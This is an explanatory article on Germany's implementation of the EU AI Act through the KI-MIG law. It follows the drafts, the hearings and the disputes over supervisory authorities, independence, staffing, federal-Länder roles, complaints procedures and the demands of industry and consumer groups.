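# Should Germany implement the EU AI Act minimally or add national safeguards?

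## What the EU AI Act leaves Germany to decide, and the debate up to early 2025

Germany's law for carrying out the EU AI Act took effect on 29 July 2026. The *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (2026) (KI-MIG), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for supervising AI wherever the law names no other authority. The Bundesnetzagentur is the federal regulator of telecoms, energy, post and rail.

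For two years before that, Germans had argued over how much such a law should contain. Industry associations wanted a "1:1" law that did only what the EU requires. Consumer groups, trade unions and digital-rights groups wanted Germany to add protections where the AI Act allows. How much Germany can add depends on what kind of law the Act is.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. It permits high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or rates borrowers, if companies manage the risks, document the system and ensure human oversight. Certain other systems carry transparency duties; for example, a chatbot's users must be told that they are talking to a machine. Most remaining AI carries hardly any duties. In a written statement for the German parliament, *Nationale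 Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2024) called the Act at its core a product safety regulation. Market surveillance authorities police AI much as they police toys or electrical goods, by checking systems on the market and ordering corrections, withdrawals or fines where necessary.

### Why "1:1" means less here than usual

The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets an aim, and each member state writes its own law to reach it. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so courts, authorities and companies all work from the same text, and no national parliament has to pass it into national law.

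With a directive, national drafters write every duty into national law, and they can lower a threshold or add a reporting form as they do so. This is usually called gold-plating, in German as well as English. People who call for "1:1 implementation" want drafters to stop doing it.

The AI Act is a regulation, so its duties for hiring software bind a company in Hamburg whatever the Bundestag does. German law cannot weaken these duties and need not repeat them. Minimal, or "1:1", implementation therefore roughly means naming the authorities, setting the procedures and fines, and leaving the optional clauses unused. Even this requires Germany to make choices of its own, because the Act leaves some compulsory decisions open, such as how many staff the German supervisor should have and who should advise it.

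### What a member state must, may and may not do

The AI Act requires every member state to make certain decisions. Each had to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority by 2 August 2025. The notifying authority approves the testing organisations, such as Germany's TÜV, that certify products. One authority must also serve as the contact point for Brussels. The first German draft law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz und Bundesministerium der Justiz), adds rules on penalties and enforcement to the list. Each state also needs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test AI systems with an authority's guidance. National law also determines who keeps the technical documents when the maker of a high-risk system goes out of business.

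The Act sets a default supervisor for AI in several areas. The authority that already oversees machinery or medical devices also oversees the AI inside them, and the financial supervisor oversees AI in financial services. A member state may choose a different supervisor for finance, as the European Commission's Kilian Groß explained in written answers that the Bundestag published. For policing, border control and justice, the Act requires an especially independent supervisor. This requirement later led to a dispute with Germany's data protection authorities.

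Other decisions are explicitly optional under the Act. Member states may give workers more protection than the Act does, allow limited exceptions to the EU ban on live biometric identification by police, and adopt stricter rules for biometric searches of recorded footage.

Beyond that, the Act fully harmonises the rules, so Germany could not lawfully require every AI system to obtain a German certificate before sale in addition to completing the EU procedure.

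The hard cases are national rules that the Act neither expressly permits nor clearly excludes. Groß set out the Commission's view of them at a Bundestag hearing on 15 May 2024, recorded verbatim in the *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). Groß first said that stricter national measures need an express basis in the Act. Groß then added that states can in principle regulate how people use AI, provided the rules do not affect the placing of products on the market, because that would endanger the single market.

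The two statements do not fully agree. The Act's first recital, part of the preamble that guides its interpretation, also leaves member states less room than Groß does, because it rules out national restrictions on the development, marketing *and use* of AI systems unless the Act authorises them. The Court of Justice has final authority and is not bound by a Commission official's reading. The workable test for a national addition that the Act does not list is whether it hinders the free movement of AI systems between member states. A rule on use can also fail that test if it is so broad that nobody in Germany would still buy the product.

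Among the demands in the German debate, an advisory board for the supervisor passes the test because it affects no product. A register of the AI systems that public offices use probably passes too, because it binds the offices and foreign suppliers can sell to them as before. National rules on training data are more doubtful. In June 2024 the Bankenverband (2024) and other business associations asked for a guarantee that there would be none, because such rules could make a trained model hard or impossible to use across borders. If the rules had that effect on models for sale, they would come very close to what the Act forbids.

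### Bitkom's case against gold-plating

The digital industry association Bitkom, which has more than 2,200 member companies, has made the longest general argument for 1:1 implementation. Its *Gold-Plating beenden, Wettbewerbsfähigkeit stärken*, from April 2025, is a table of German rules that Bitkom believes exceed EU requirements. In a short introduction, Bitkom argues that national additions often mean more bureaucracy, slower permits and higher costs, without necessarily benefiting consumers, and that they split a market that should have one set of rules.

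Data centres are a typical example. The EU's energy efficiency directive requires operators to report their consumption so that the EU can evaluate the figures before deciding on further measures. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act already sets binding efficiency values and quotas for reused energy. Bitkom objects that Germany is the only EU country to have done so, that the values are impractical for many sites, and that waste heat is of little use where there is no customer or pipe to take it. It adds that data centres can often be built elsewhere.

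Most of the entries concern directives, but one concerns a regulation, which is what the AI Act is. The EU's battery regulation does not require online platforms to check whether a battery's maker has registered. A German bill added that duty, with fines of up to €100,000. Bitkom called the addition inadmissible, rather than merely unwise, because the regulation harmonises fully. Applied to AI, that argument would rule out any German product rule, but not the additions that the AI Act expressly allows.

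Bitkom also applies the word to more than legislation. Its examples include the financial supervisor BaFin, which requires video calls to identify new bank customers, while most member states accept automated checks. That requirement comes from BaFin's strict reading of EU law rather than from parliament. This wider meaning matters for AI because a supervisor can apply the rules strictly even if the national statute adds nothing to them.

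The list contains no estimate of what the rules cost companies. It also includes some rules that a consumer organisation would defend, such as a customer's right to pay less when the internet connection is slower than promised. People fairly often disagree about whether a rule is gold-plating or consumer protection, and calling it gold-plating does not help to decide who is right.

The overview has no entry on the AI Act and mentions artificial intelligence only as a means of identifying bank customers. Bitkom still had not added an entry when it reissued the overview in July 2026, weeks after the Bundestag had passed the KI-MIG. This is weak evidence that the association was content with the law, since the reissue still opens with demands for "the coming" parliamentary term and carries a 2025 copyright line. Bitkom argued about the KI-MIG in separate statements. In Bitkom's *Beim AI Act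 sind noch viele Fragen offen* (2024), published on the day the European Parliament voted on the Act in March 2024, its president, Ralf Wintergerst, had already warned that Berlin must not repeat the mistakes of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and lace the national "corset" of rules too tightly.

### The hearing of 15 May 2024

The Bundestag's digital committee held its hearing on "national leeway" six days before EU member states gave the Act final approval, and before any German bill existed. Eight experts and Groß spoke.

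| Speaker | On national additions | On supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Nicole Büttner-Thiel, Startup-Verband (start-ups) | Use few of the options; avoid a patchwork in the EU | One contact point, clear powers |
| Lina Ehrig, vzbv (consumer organisations) | A say for consumer representatives, an advisory board, a ban on biometric identification by private firms in public places | Leaned towards the Bundesnetzagentur |
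| Lajla Fetic, AI governance expert | Wanted expertise on fundamental rights in the authority | Federal coordination; the choice of authority is political |
| Patrick Glauner, Deggendorf Institute of Technology | None; considers the Act itself unnecessary | Specialist authorities, not data or consumer protection bodies |
| Robert Kilian, KI Bundesverband (AI companies) | Lean implementation, no double regulation | An existing federal authority, for example the Bundesnetzagentur |
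| David Roth-Isigkeit, University of Speyer | A matter for political decision | Centralise at federal level |
| Oliver Suchy, DGB (trade unions) | Binding rules for AI at work | Good rules inside companies would leave the authority less to do |
| Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, AlgorithmWatch (digital rights) | A register for the whole public sector, an advisory board, a complete ban on biometric identification in public | An effective complaints procedure |
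| Kilian Groß, European Commission | Only within the limits of the Act | For member states to decide, and soon |

In the debate over new duties, Büttner-Thiel argued that founders aim at the European market from the first day, so every national variation slows them down. Ehrig argued that people would get little from the Act's rights to complain and to have certain AI decisions explained unless the German authority was designed with those rights in mind. These positions are compatible, since a simple complaints form for customers in Germany does not hinder a company's business elsewhere in the EU. The camps did conflict over work and biometrics. Even the history of the clause on workers was disputed. Suchy read it as a call to the German legislature to act, while Kilian traced it to member states, especially Spain, that wanted to keep rules they already had.

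Industry and consumer advocates surprisingly agreed on supervision. Both wanted a single federal contact point instead of having to deal with many authorities. Glauner recalled hearing that Germany has 200 or 300 market surveillance bodies. Several speakers had in mind the GDPR, which the Länder (Germany's 16 states) enforce separately for most companies. Kilian reported founders' complaints that data protection authorities are much more demanding in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich. These complaints are anecdotal, but nobody in the Bundestag record argued for copying this model. Only Glauner doubted that a single AI authority could work, because AI is built into tractors and machine tools, which the supervisor also has to understand.

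Germany's constitution restricts the mixing of federal and Länder administration. Roth-Isigkeit argued that supervision by a central federal authority or by the Länder would be lawful, but that a federal competence centre working with the Länder's sector authorities would not. Fetic and Kilian had each just recommended something similar to such a centre.

The parties' choice of whom to question foreshadowed the later votes. The CDU/CSU questioned Kilian, the FDP Büttner-Thiel and the AfD Glauner. The Greens questioned Ehrig, the Left Vieth-Ditlmann, and the SPD Fetic and Suchy. When the committee chair, Tabea Rößner of the Greens, asked whether the advisory board was a good idea, Groß replied that this was up to the member states.

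Industry maintained its position afterwards. When the Act received final approval on 21 May 2024, Daniel Abbou, managing director of the KI Bundesverband (2024), said that differing national interpretations would only harm Europe's AI companies.

### The first draft law

The title page of Germany's first draft names the economy ministry, then under Robert Habeck of the Greens, and the justice ministry. The ministry for digital affairs and transport, then under Volker Wissing, did not write it. According to an earlier government reply printed by the Bundestag, the economy and justice ministries jointly led on the AI Act under a decree of December 2021, while the digital ministry presented the agreed German position in the EU Council. The officials whom Rößner welcomed to the May hearing also came from the economy and justice ministries.

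The draft's title page is undated, but the draft must have been written between August 2024 and spring 2025. The text treats the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024 as past and the deadline of 2 August 2025 as still ahead, and the title page uses the economy ministry's name from before May 2025, when it changed. The draft was a Referentenentwurf, a ministry draft that the cabinet had not adopted. Its core was a statute called the KI-Marktüberwachungsgesetz (KIMÜG).

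The draft KIMÜG made the Bundesnetzagentur the default market surveillance and notifying authority. Existing product authorities would remain responsible for their products, and the financial supervisors for finance. The draft placed an independent chamber for sensitive areas such as policing inside the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. It also placed a coordination centre there to lend the other authorities expertise and work towards uniform answers. This was close to the arrangement that Roth-Isigkeit had called unconstitutional. The drafters allowed the centre to coordinate and to help on request, but not to instruct anyone, perhaps to avoid this problem.

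According to the economy and justice ministries, the draft law would create no new obligations, which is nearly right. One section makes whoever winds up an AI provider's business responsible for keeping its documents, but the AI Act requires states to settle that point. The draft's priority access to the sandbox for small firms and start-ups also only carries out a duty from the Act. On one point where the Act left a choice, the drafters favoured companies. A plan to test a high-risk system in real conditions would count as approved if the Bundesnetzagentur had not replied within 30 days.

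The draft partly met the vzbv's request for a single point of contact. People could send any complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur, which would forward it where necessary, but Ehrig had wanted the agency to stay responsible until the complaint was resolved. The draft left out the advisory board, the public register, the workplace rules and the ban on biometric identification, so it was in effect a 1:1 implementation of the Act.

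The ministries calculated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 129 posts by 2027 and about €17 million a year in running costs, plus €1.4 million for software, research and similar expenses. They had also considered a single authority for all AI products, possibly under a treaty with the Länder, but rejected it mainly because there was no time.

The draft containing these figures was unfinished. The ministries had yet to agree how to split the costs, and the text has "x:y" in place of the ratio. A bracketed note marks a passage to be checked after stakeholders have commented, so formal consultation was still to come. The early reactions therefore concern the plan for a law more than its wording. The energy association BDEW published its comments in August 2024, according to its later paper *Öffentliche Konsultation zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*.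 The Bankenverband's request in June for one central authority alongside the existing sector supervisors matches the draft's proposal.

On 6 November 2024 the coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP broke apart. Wissing left the FDP, stayed in office and also took over the justice ministry. If work on the draft continued after that, he became one of the two ministers responsible for it, as justice minister. The remaining government had no majority, and new elections followed in February 2025. Lack of time probably did more to stop the draft than any objection to it. The Act's bans began to apply that month, but there was no German authority to enforce them.

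Germany then missed the August deadline too, as the Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute in Berlin, noted in its comments on the next attempt to implement the Act. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, a ministry that had not existed a year earlier, made that attempt in September 2025 with *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025). The statute's name now included the promotion of innovation.

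## The 2025 and 2026 drafts and the dispute over who should supervise AI

The new draft is dated 11 September 2025, almost six weeks after the EU deadline. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, under Karsten Wildberger, kept most of the previous government's planned structure, including the chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur for AI used in policing, migration, justice and elections. The ministries had not yet agreed on funding, so the pages on costs contain only notes in square brackets.

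The cabinet adopted a revised bill, the Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), on 11 February 2026, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz sent it to the Bundestag on 9 March. It differed from Wildberger's September draft mainly in the role it gave the Länder. Under that draft, the chamber would also have supervised state police forces. Under the bill, each Land supervises the AI that its own public bodies use, including its police and municipalities, and authorities under state law supervise media companies' AI for journalism and advertising. The bill also expanded BaFin's role from only high-risk systems to all AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity.

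The government also added a clause for the tax administration. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a federal tax authority of breaking the AI Act, it may use its powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the ministry has not agreed by the agency's deadline, it takes over the case and so judges authorities that answer to it. The government cited tax secrecy and the constitution's rules on tax administration as justification. The clause is still hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that supervisors be independent and impartial, but it remained in the final law.

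The measures to promote innovation are modest. The Bundesnetzagentur has to inform and train companies, bring them together and help write technical standards, which by the bill's figures takes about two full-time posts. The final law gives priority in the sandbox to universities, their spin-offs and research institutes, as well as to small firms and start-ups. The budget is based on a sandbox that offers regulatory guidance but no computing power or data. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments, objected that without these it would be much harder to develop and train AI there.

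### From 129 posts to 43

The consumer federation vzbv points out that the planned posts at the Bundesnetzagentur fell from 129 to 43. Both numbers match the drafts. The budget fell much less, from €17 or €18 million a year to €13.5 million. Nearly half of that, €6.3 million, is for running costs such as IT, the sandbox and outside experts. According to the Bundesregierung, the agency needs outside experts because its own staff often lack specialised AI knowledge.

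The bill's cost section doesn't explain the cut. The government notes only that its estimates are very uncertain and that it may have to adjust the numbers after an evaluation. It also wants the authorities to automate their own work with AI where possible and economical. Some of the work has moved to the Länder, which now supervise their own public bodies. Four other federal bodies, including the cybersecurity agency BSI, are to receive about 31 posts for AI. Even with these, the total is only about 74, not counting BaFin.

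The cost table lists the working minutes for each task, which add up almost exactly to the 43 posts at 1,600 hours a year per post. About 18 of these are for market surveillance itself, including the chamber's work. Complaints and real-world tests get nearly six each, and the coordination centre gets four. Eighteen people are not many to cover hiring, education, critical infrastructure and federal policing, though nobody yet knows how many cases will arise.

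The government expects supervision to cost €49.0 million a year across all levels of administration. The Länder and municipalities would pay most of it, €33.1 million. The government expects no cost for companies and citizens.

### Four systems and their supervisors

Section 2 of the KI-MIG, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), determines who supervises what.

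| System | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A private firm's tool for ranking job applicants | Bundesnetzagentur | Default rule, paragraph 1 |
| A bank's credit score | BaFin | Direct connection with a regulated financial activity, paragraph 3 |
| A high-risk system of the federal police | Independent chamber (UKIM) in the Bundesnetzagentur | Sensitive area, paragraph 5 |
| The same system at a state police force | Authority chosen by the Land | Public body of a Land, paragraph 6 |

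The hiring tool stays with the Bundesnetzagentur even if the employer is a bank, so a bank has two AI supervisors. The Bundesrat wanted BaFin to supervise all of a bank's AI, and asked who would be responsible for internal risk management software, which is connected with lending but perhaps not directly. The Bundesregierung (2026) replied that recruitment lies far outside BaFin's expertise, that most cases are clear and that practice will quickly settle the rest. This is convincing for credit scores and hiring tools. A credit bureau that BaFin does not supervise would probably fall under the default rule, so a bank and the bureau that supplies its scores could have different supervisors.

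The chamber has weaker means against the federal police than the Bundesnetzagentur has against a company. German law rules out fines against public bodies. Before acting, the chamber must let the authority that oversees the police comment. A supervisor may skip this step in an emergency when dealing with other public bodies, but not with law enforcement. The chamber also may not review whether the police were right to order biometric identification in an individual case.

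For the state police force, the KI-MIG leaves the choice of supervisor to the Land, which could name its data protection commissioner. Any authority it chooses must meet the same EU standard of independence as the federal chamber. It is unclear who supervises the private company that sold the software, because the Land's authority is responsible for "cases" in which state bodies use AI, and this could mean only the police's conduct or the whole system.

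### The coordination centre and the 30-day rule

The Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre is supposed to keep the answers of the many authorities involved consistent. Wildberger's first version gave the centre three tasks, while the version published in the Bundesgesetzblatt lists five, including training material and regularly involving civil society, trade unions, business and researchers.

The centre still cannot order a state authority to do anything. The Bundesrat wanted one authority to check an AI system and the others to accept the result, and it asked for a study of whether this could become binding. The Bundesregierung refused, citing the constitutional ban on mixing federal and state administration. Roth-Isigkeit had raised the same objection at the 2024 hearing, and the government's answer is that the centre only advises. That probably makes the centre lawful, but if two Länder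 disagree about the same software, it can only try to persuade them.

The KI-MIG also keeps the previous draft's 30-day rule for testing high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, for example on real job applicants. The responsible authority has to approve a company's test plan if it meets the Act's conditions, and the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. Even then, the company must meet the Act's other conditions for such tests. Any reply, even a request for missing documents, presumably prevents automatic approval.

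How often authorities stay silent will depend on how many staff they have. The bill allows for nearly six posts at the Bundesnetzagentur to handle these tests, but for all 16 Länder together it allows for working time equal to fewer than two posts. The rule covers the whole list of high-risk areas, including policing.

### Article 74(8) and the data protection authorities

Article 74(8) of the AI Act gives member states two options for supervising AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. They can name the data protection authorities that work under the GDPR or the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement, or they can name any other authority under the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of that directive. These articles require the authority to be completely independent, take no instructions, and have qualified members and its own staff and budget.

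The DSK, the joint conference of the federal and state data protection authorities, had claimed this role for its members since 2024. The federal government considered giving the federal part to the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection (BfDI) but decided against it for three reasons. Companies and public bodies might not know which authority to turn to. Data protection authorities might read the Act differently, since they concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. And two authorities would compete for the same few AI specialists.

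The shortage of specialists is the strongest of these arguments. The concern that authorities would interpret the law differently is less convincing because the same bill divides supervision among product authorities, BaFin, media regulators and the 16 Länder. A Land may even have a data protection authority supervise the AI its police use, which could lead to the two interpretations the government wanted to avoid.

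Before a Bundestag hearing on 23 March 2026, the commissioner replied in her *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) that the passage about data protection authorities was a problematic generalisation. She pointed out that the AI Act uses their independence as the standard for the most sensitive areas, and that protecting fundamental rights is part of AI regulation, not opposed to it.

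However, the BfDI asked for cooperation and did not expressly ask to take over the chamber's job. She wanted data protection authorities to write binding guidelines for market surveillance authorities to use when a case raises data protection questions. In complex cases, market surveillance authorities should have to obtain an assessment from the data protection authorities. She based this on a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice, under which authorities that examine data protection questions in their own work must cooperate loyally with the responsible data protection authority.

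She got less than this in the final law. Market surveillance authorities must involve data protection authorities where the latter's responsibilities are affected, but there are no binding guidelines. The data protection authorities have a firmer role in the sandbox, where they assess whether a project may reuse personal data under the Act's special rule for sandboxes. The bill includes 4.6 posts for the BfDI's cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur.

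### How independent is the chamber?

The chamber consists of the agency's president and two vice-presidents. Under the law, it is completely independent and may not seek or accept instructions. Staff answer only to its members while working for it. It must report to the Bundestag every year, with the first report due by 31 March 2027.

AlgorithmWatch's *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (Sombetzki, 2026) objected that the bill asserts this independence without securing it. The agency's advisory council proposes candidates for the three posts, but the government makes the final decision. By contrast, the Bundestag elects the BfDI, who is subject only to the law and has her own budget. Sombetzki also doubted the members' expertise, since one vice-president is responsible only for energy. The KI-MIG does not require relevant qualifications for the chamber, although the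 law on digital services requires them for the head of Germany's coordination office for online platforms.

Sombetzki's argument about appointments is weaker than it looks, because the directive lets a government appoint the members of a data protection authority if the procedure is transparent. She also reads Article 74(8) as a general preference for data protection authorities, although its text permits both solutions. The stronger objection is that the chamber's three members also run an agency whose other AI work the digital ministry supervises. They take no instructions as members of the chamber, but they depend on the agency's staff and money, so it is doubtful whether they can be completely independent.

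The Bundesrat shared these doubts. It asked the government to consider including the data protection authorities in the chamber to avoid EU infringement proceedings. The government replied that it had already examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met Articles 41 to 44, but it gave no reasons. According to the bill, the government had considered making the whole agency, or one department of it, independent, and chose a model similar to the chambers that already decide regulatory cases there. It described the result as a balance between legal requirements and practical feasibility. That description is surprising because the chamber has to meet the legal requirements in full. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether it does.

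### The Länder ask for less power

The Länder usually defend their responsibilities in disputes over German federalism, but in this one they tried to give some up. In its opinion of 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat praised the government for implementing the Act as leanly as possible and without additional national requirements, but objected to the amount of work left to the Länder.

The Bundesrat wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to also supervise AI in products such as machines and medical devices. It asked for a clause that would let a state transfer the supervision of its own public bodies to the federal level by treaty. It feared that many state authorities would examine the same systems, reach different results and compete for scarce experts. It warned that the resulting delays for the police could endanger public security. It could also point to an agreement of 4 December 2025, in which the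 chancellor and the heads of the state governments had named the AI Act as a field for joint enforcement.

The Länder, for example, develop tax software together, with one Land writing a program that all of them use. Under the bill, up to 16 authorities could assess the same program. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority responsible for the Land that wrote the program should decide for all of them, as data protection law already provides for such software. The government promised to examine the idea, but the final law does not contain it.

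The Bundesregierung rejected most of the other requests. It argued that an AI system in a machine can only be assessed together with the machine, and many industries had asked to keep the authorities they already knew. It saw serious constitutional obstacles to a federal authority supervising state bodies, and Hamburg also thought the constitution required supervision by the states. The government accepted the Bundesrat's warning about the police almost word for word, but offered only close coordination as a remedy.

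Industry feared 16 different regimes because of its experience with data protection. Most software companies avoid this problem under the KI-MIG. A hiring tool for private employers, for example, has one supervisor for the whole country. Manufacturers still face the risk, because Land authorities carry out much of the surveillance of physical products. Companies that sell to police forces, schools or town halls in several Länder also face it.

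The government and the Bundesrat also disagreed about money. The government put the one-off cost for all Länder and municipalities at €28,000, which the Bundesrat called unrealistic for building new supervisory structures. The government replied that it had surveyed Länder representing 76.5% of all state market surveillance and extrapolated from their answers. The Bundesrat said those answers were unreliable because the deadlines had been too short for a proper estimate, especially for the new task of supervising state bodies. The bill's explanation of the largest item, €26.1 million a year, mentions only the product authorities, so the Bundesrat had good reason to ask for a breakdown. The Bundesrat also wanted the federal government to pay, but the government answered that under the constitution each level of government pays for its own tasks.

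The government said it was still examining the treaty. Yet the bill had repeated the previous government's argument that there was no time to conclude one before the EU deadline, although that deadline had passed six months earlier. The final law has no treaty clause, but it allows a joint committee of federal and state authorities. The government also refused the Länder a 12-month transition period, because the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to supervise their public bodies in the meantime. The Länder therefore became responsible for supervising these bodies on 29 July 2026, whether or not they had an authority ready.

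## What industry, consumer groups and parties demanded, and what parliament passed

The Bundestag's digital committee questioned ten experts about the government's bill on 23 March 2026, three days after the first reading. Three of them head authorities that the law gives new tasks: Klaus Müller of the Bundesnetzagentur, Claudia Plattner of the cybersecurity agency BSI, and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the data protection commissioner. The list of experts in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) includes nobody from the trade unions, which had taken part in 2024, or from the Länder, which were to bear most of the cost.

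Four associations sent witnesses: Bitkom, the KI Bundesverband, the vzbv and AlgorithmWatch. All four wanted parliament to add something to the bill, so the slogan "1:1" describes their demands poorly. It is more useful to compare the demands by whether they would help enforce a duty already in the AI Act or create a new one, and by who would have to bear that duty.

### Industry's fear of strict authorities

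Bitkom thought the bill was going in the right direction, but its witness, Pawelczyk (2026), in *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, wanted the law to commit Germany to avoiding gold-plating. In the section on gold-plating, Pawelczyk named no provision of the bill that goes beyond the AI Act. Pawelczyk worried that German authorities would read the Act more strictly than authorities elsewhere, especially when checking whether a system conforms to it. Pawelczyk cited data protection as the precedent, without giving an example, and proposed a clause requiring German supervisors to align their practice closely with that of other member states.

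Such a clause would not itself have been gold-plating, since the AI Act is partly meant to ensure a common reading of the rules. But the clause would have settled few cases, because when a German and a Spanish authority read a rule differently, the German reading may be the correct one.

Pawelczyk's statement also cites a survey on its opening page in which 93% of companies rated the effort of implementing the AI Act as rather high or very high. The statement omits the number of companies surveyed and the wording of the question, so readers can't tell whether the figure describes German business in general or only firms that use AI. The figure also measures the burden of the EU Act itself, which no German law can reduce, so it is not evidence of gold-plating.

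The other business associations shared the worry. The BDI, the federation of German industry, asked in its *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that authorities not check firms based in Germany more strictly than firms elsewhere in the EU. The DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's 79 chambers of commerce, went further in its statement *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) and proposed requiring supervisors to use their discretion "as far as possible" to promote innovation. The AI Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a national instruction to favour innovation would itself have been a legally risky addition to the Act.

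Only the DIHK reported a complaint about gold-plating in the strict sense. Some of its companies disliked two of the innovation measures that the bill assigns to the Bundesnetzagentur, because they go beyond the AI Act. Other companies wanted more such measures.

### One authority in charge

A company may sell the same AI system to banks, town halls and machine builders. BaFin, a Land authority and a product authority could then all investigate it, each with full powers. Pawelczyk wanted one of them to take the lead and the coordination centre to settle overlaps before any of them takes enforcement action.

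Kilian (2026) worked out a milder version for the KI Bundesverband in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*. The Bundesnetzagentur would normally draft a common position on questions of principle. A Land authority could depart from it, but would have to explain why and notify the coordination centre. Because the Land would keep the final decision, this "comply or explain" rule would probably have been easier to reconcile with the constitution than a binding lead authority. Neither version is gold-plating, since both concern only how authorities apply existing duties.

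Kilian also wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to issue regular circulars explaining what it expects of companies, as BaFin does, though Bitkom had criticised BaFin as too strict. Circulars make supervision more predictable but can also keep a strict national interpretation of the AI Act in place for years.

The associations agreed that business needed a formal voice but proposed different bodies, none of which the AI Act requires. Pawelczyk asked for an expert council for business, in almost the same words the BDI had used five days earlier to ask for an industry council. Kilian preferred a national advisory body with seats for small firms and start-ups. The DIHK passed on one chamber's suggestion that the coordination centre convene a board at least once a year.

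The criticism was mild overall. In its *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (February 2026), the KI Bundesverband welcomed the central contact point at the Bundesnetzagentur and asked for changes to avoid bureaucracy and disadvantages for Germany as a business location.

German law itself burdens companies through two provisions on BaFin. If BaFin orders a bank to withdraw an AI system, the bank has to obey at once, even if it challenges the order. Kilian warned that this could bankrupt a supplier with only one product, and both he and Pawelczyk wanted to limit the rule to serious dangers. The DIHK pointed out that financial firms also have to pay for BaFin's AI supervision through a levy, although the government had said the law would cost companies nothing. The amendments parliament later passed left both provisions unchanged.

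### What the vzbv wanted for consumers

Article 85 of the AI Act gives people the right to complain to a supervisory authority. The ministry draft of September 2025 required the complaint system to be easily accessible and user-friendly. The cabinet removed these words and kept only a reference to the ordinance on accessible information technology. Blinn (2026), in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, objected for the vzbv that this ordinance ensures accessibility for people with disabilities but does not ensure that a form is otherwise easy to use. The vzbv wanted the old wording restored in the law itself, because a bill's explanatory memorandum does not bind the authorities.

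Blinn's second concern was that after the Bundesnetzagentur forwarded a complaint, someone who had complained online about a bank, for example, might have to deal with another authority by letter or even fax. Under Germany's law on digital services, the Bundesnetzagentur remains the complainant's contact throughout the procedure. Blinn wanted a similar rule for AI, with all communication running through the agency's portal. This would have required a technical connection to every authority involved, including those of the Länder, but would have created no duty for companies.

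The DIHK also wanted a better complaint procedure, in which the agency would confirm receipt within seven days and report the result within 30. Those deadlines are ambitious for an agency with fewer than six posts for complaints, but the proposal shows that business did not object to a working complaint system.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people affected by certain important decisions based on a high-risk system, such as a refused loan, demand an explanation of the system's role. The bill's reasoning omitted the chapter containing this right from its list of the parts of the Act that supervisors enforce. A company that refused to explain a decision might therefore have argued that no German authority was responsible. Blinn asked for a clarification and for a duty on the Bundesnetzagentur to tell people how to use their rights, since the bill already required it to inform companies about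 theirs.

All these demands concern the enforcement of rights that people already have under EU law. Blinn's request to add the AI Act to the injunctions statute (UKlaG) was strictly a demand for 1:1 implementation. The statute lists consumer protection laws that associations can enforce in court, and the equivalent list in the EU directive on representative actions now includes the AI Act. Germany had already carried over the earlier entries, so Blinn saw no reason to leave out this one. The omission makes it less certain that the vzbv can sue a company for breaking the AI Act.

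### Who should advise the supervisor

The vzbv's proposed advisory board, by contrast, was a real addition. Blinn submitted a complete draft section and modelled the board on the one that already advises Germany's coordinator for digital services. It would have 16 members: eight from civil society (including consumer organisations), four from research and four from business associations. Individual companies could not join. The Bundestag would propose the members. They would normally meet every quarter, and the supervisors would have to answer their questions.

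The government's bill already required the coordination centre to involve civil society, trade unions, business and research appropriately and regularly. Blinn objected that one hearing a year would satisfy this wording, while companies would meet the authority regularly anyway, for instance in the sandbox. Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch supported a board for similar reasons and wanted its members to be able to commission studies and read the final reports on sandbox projects.

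A board of this kind places no duty on companies. The state pays for an office, travel expenses and attendance fees. Industry wanted councils too, so the disagreement was mainly over who would get the seats. Bitkom proposed a body for business alone, while the vzbv proposed giving business a quarter of the seats.

### A public register of government AI

AlgorithmWatch asked for the most substantial new duty, a compulsory public register of all automated decision systems in federal authorities. Each entry would state what problem the system is meant to solve, how it affects fundamental rights, how much energy it uses and who is responsible for it. The AI Act already provides for an EU database in which public bodies must register the high-risk systems they use, but AlgorithmWatch's Sombetzki expects it to cover only a few of the systems in use and to contain little about each.

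The digital ministry already runs a "marketplace of AI possibilities", where authorities can present their applications. Entries are voluntary, so it will always have gaps. The register would have been compulsory, but only at federal level, because the Bundestag generally cannot impose such a duty on the Länder. It would therefore have left out most schools and town halls, as well as the state police.

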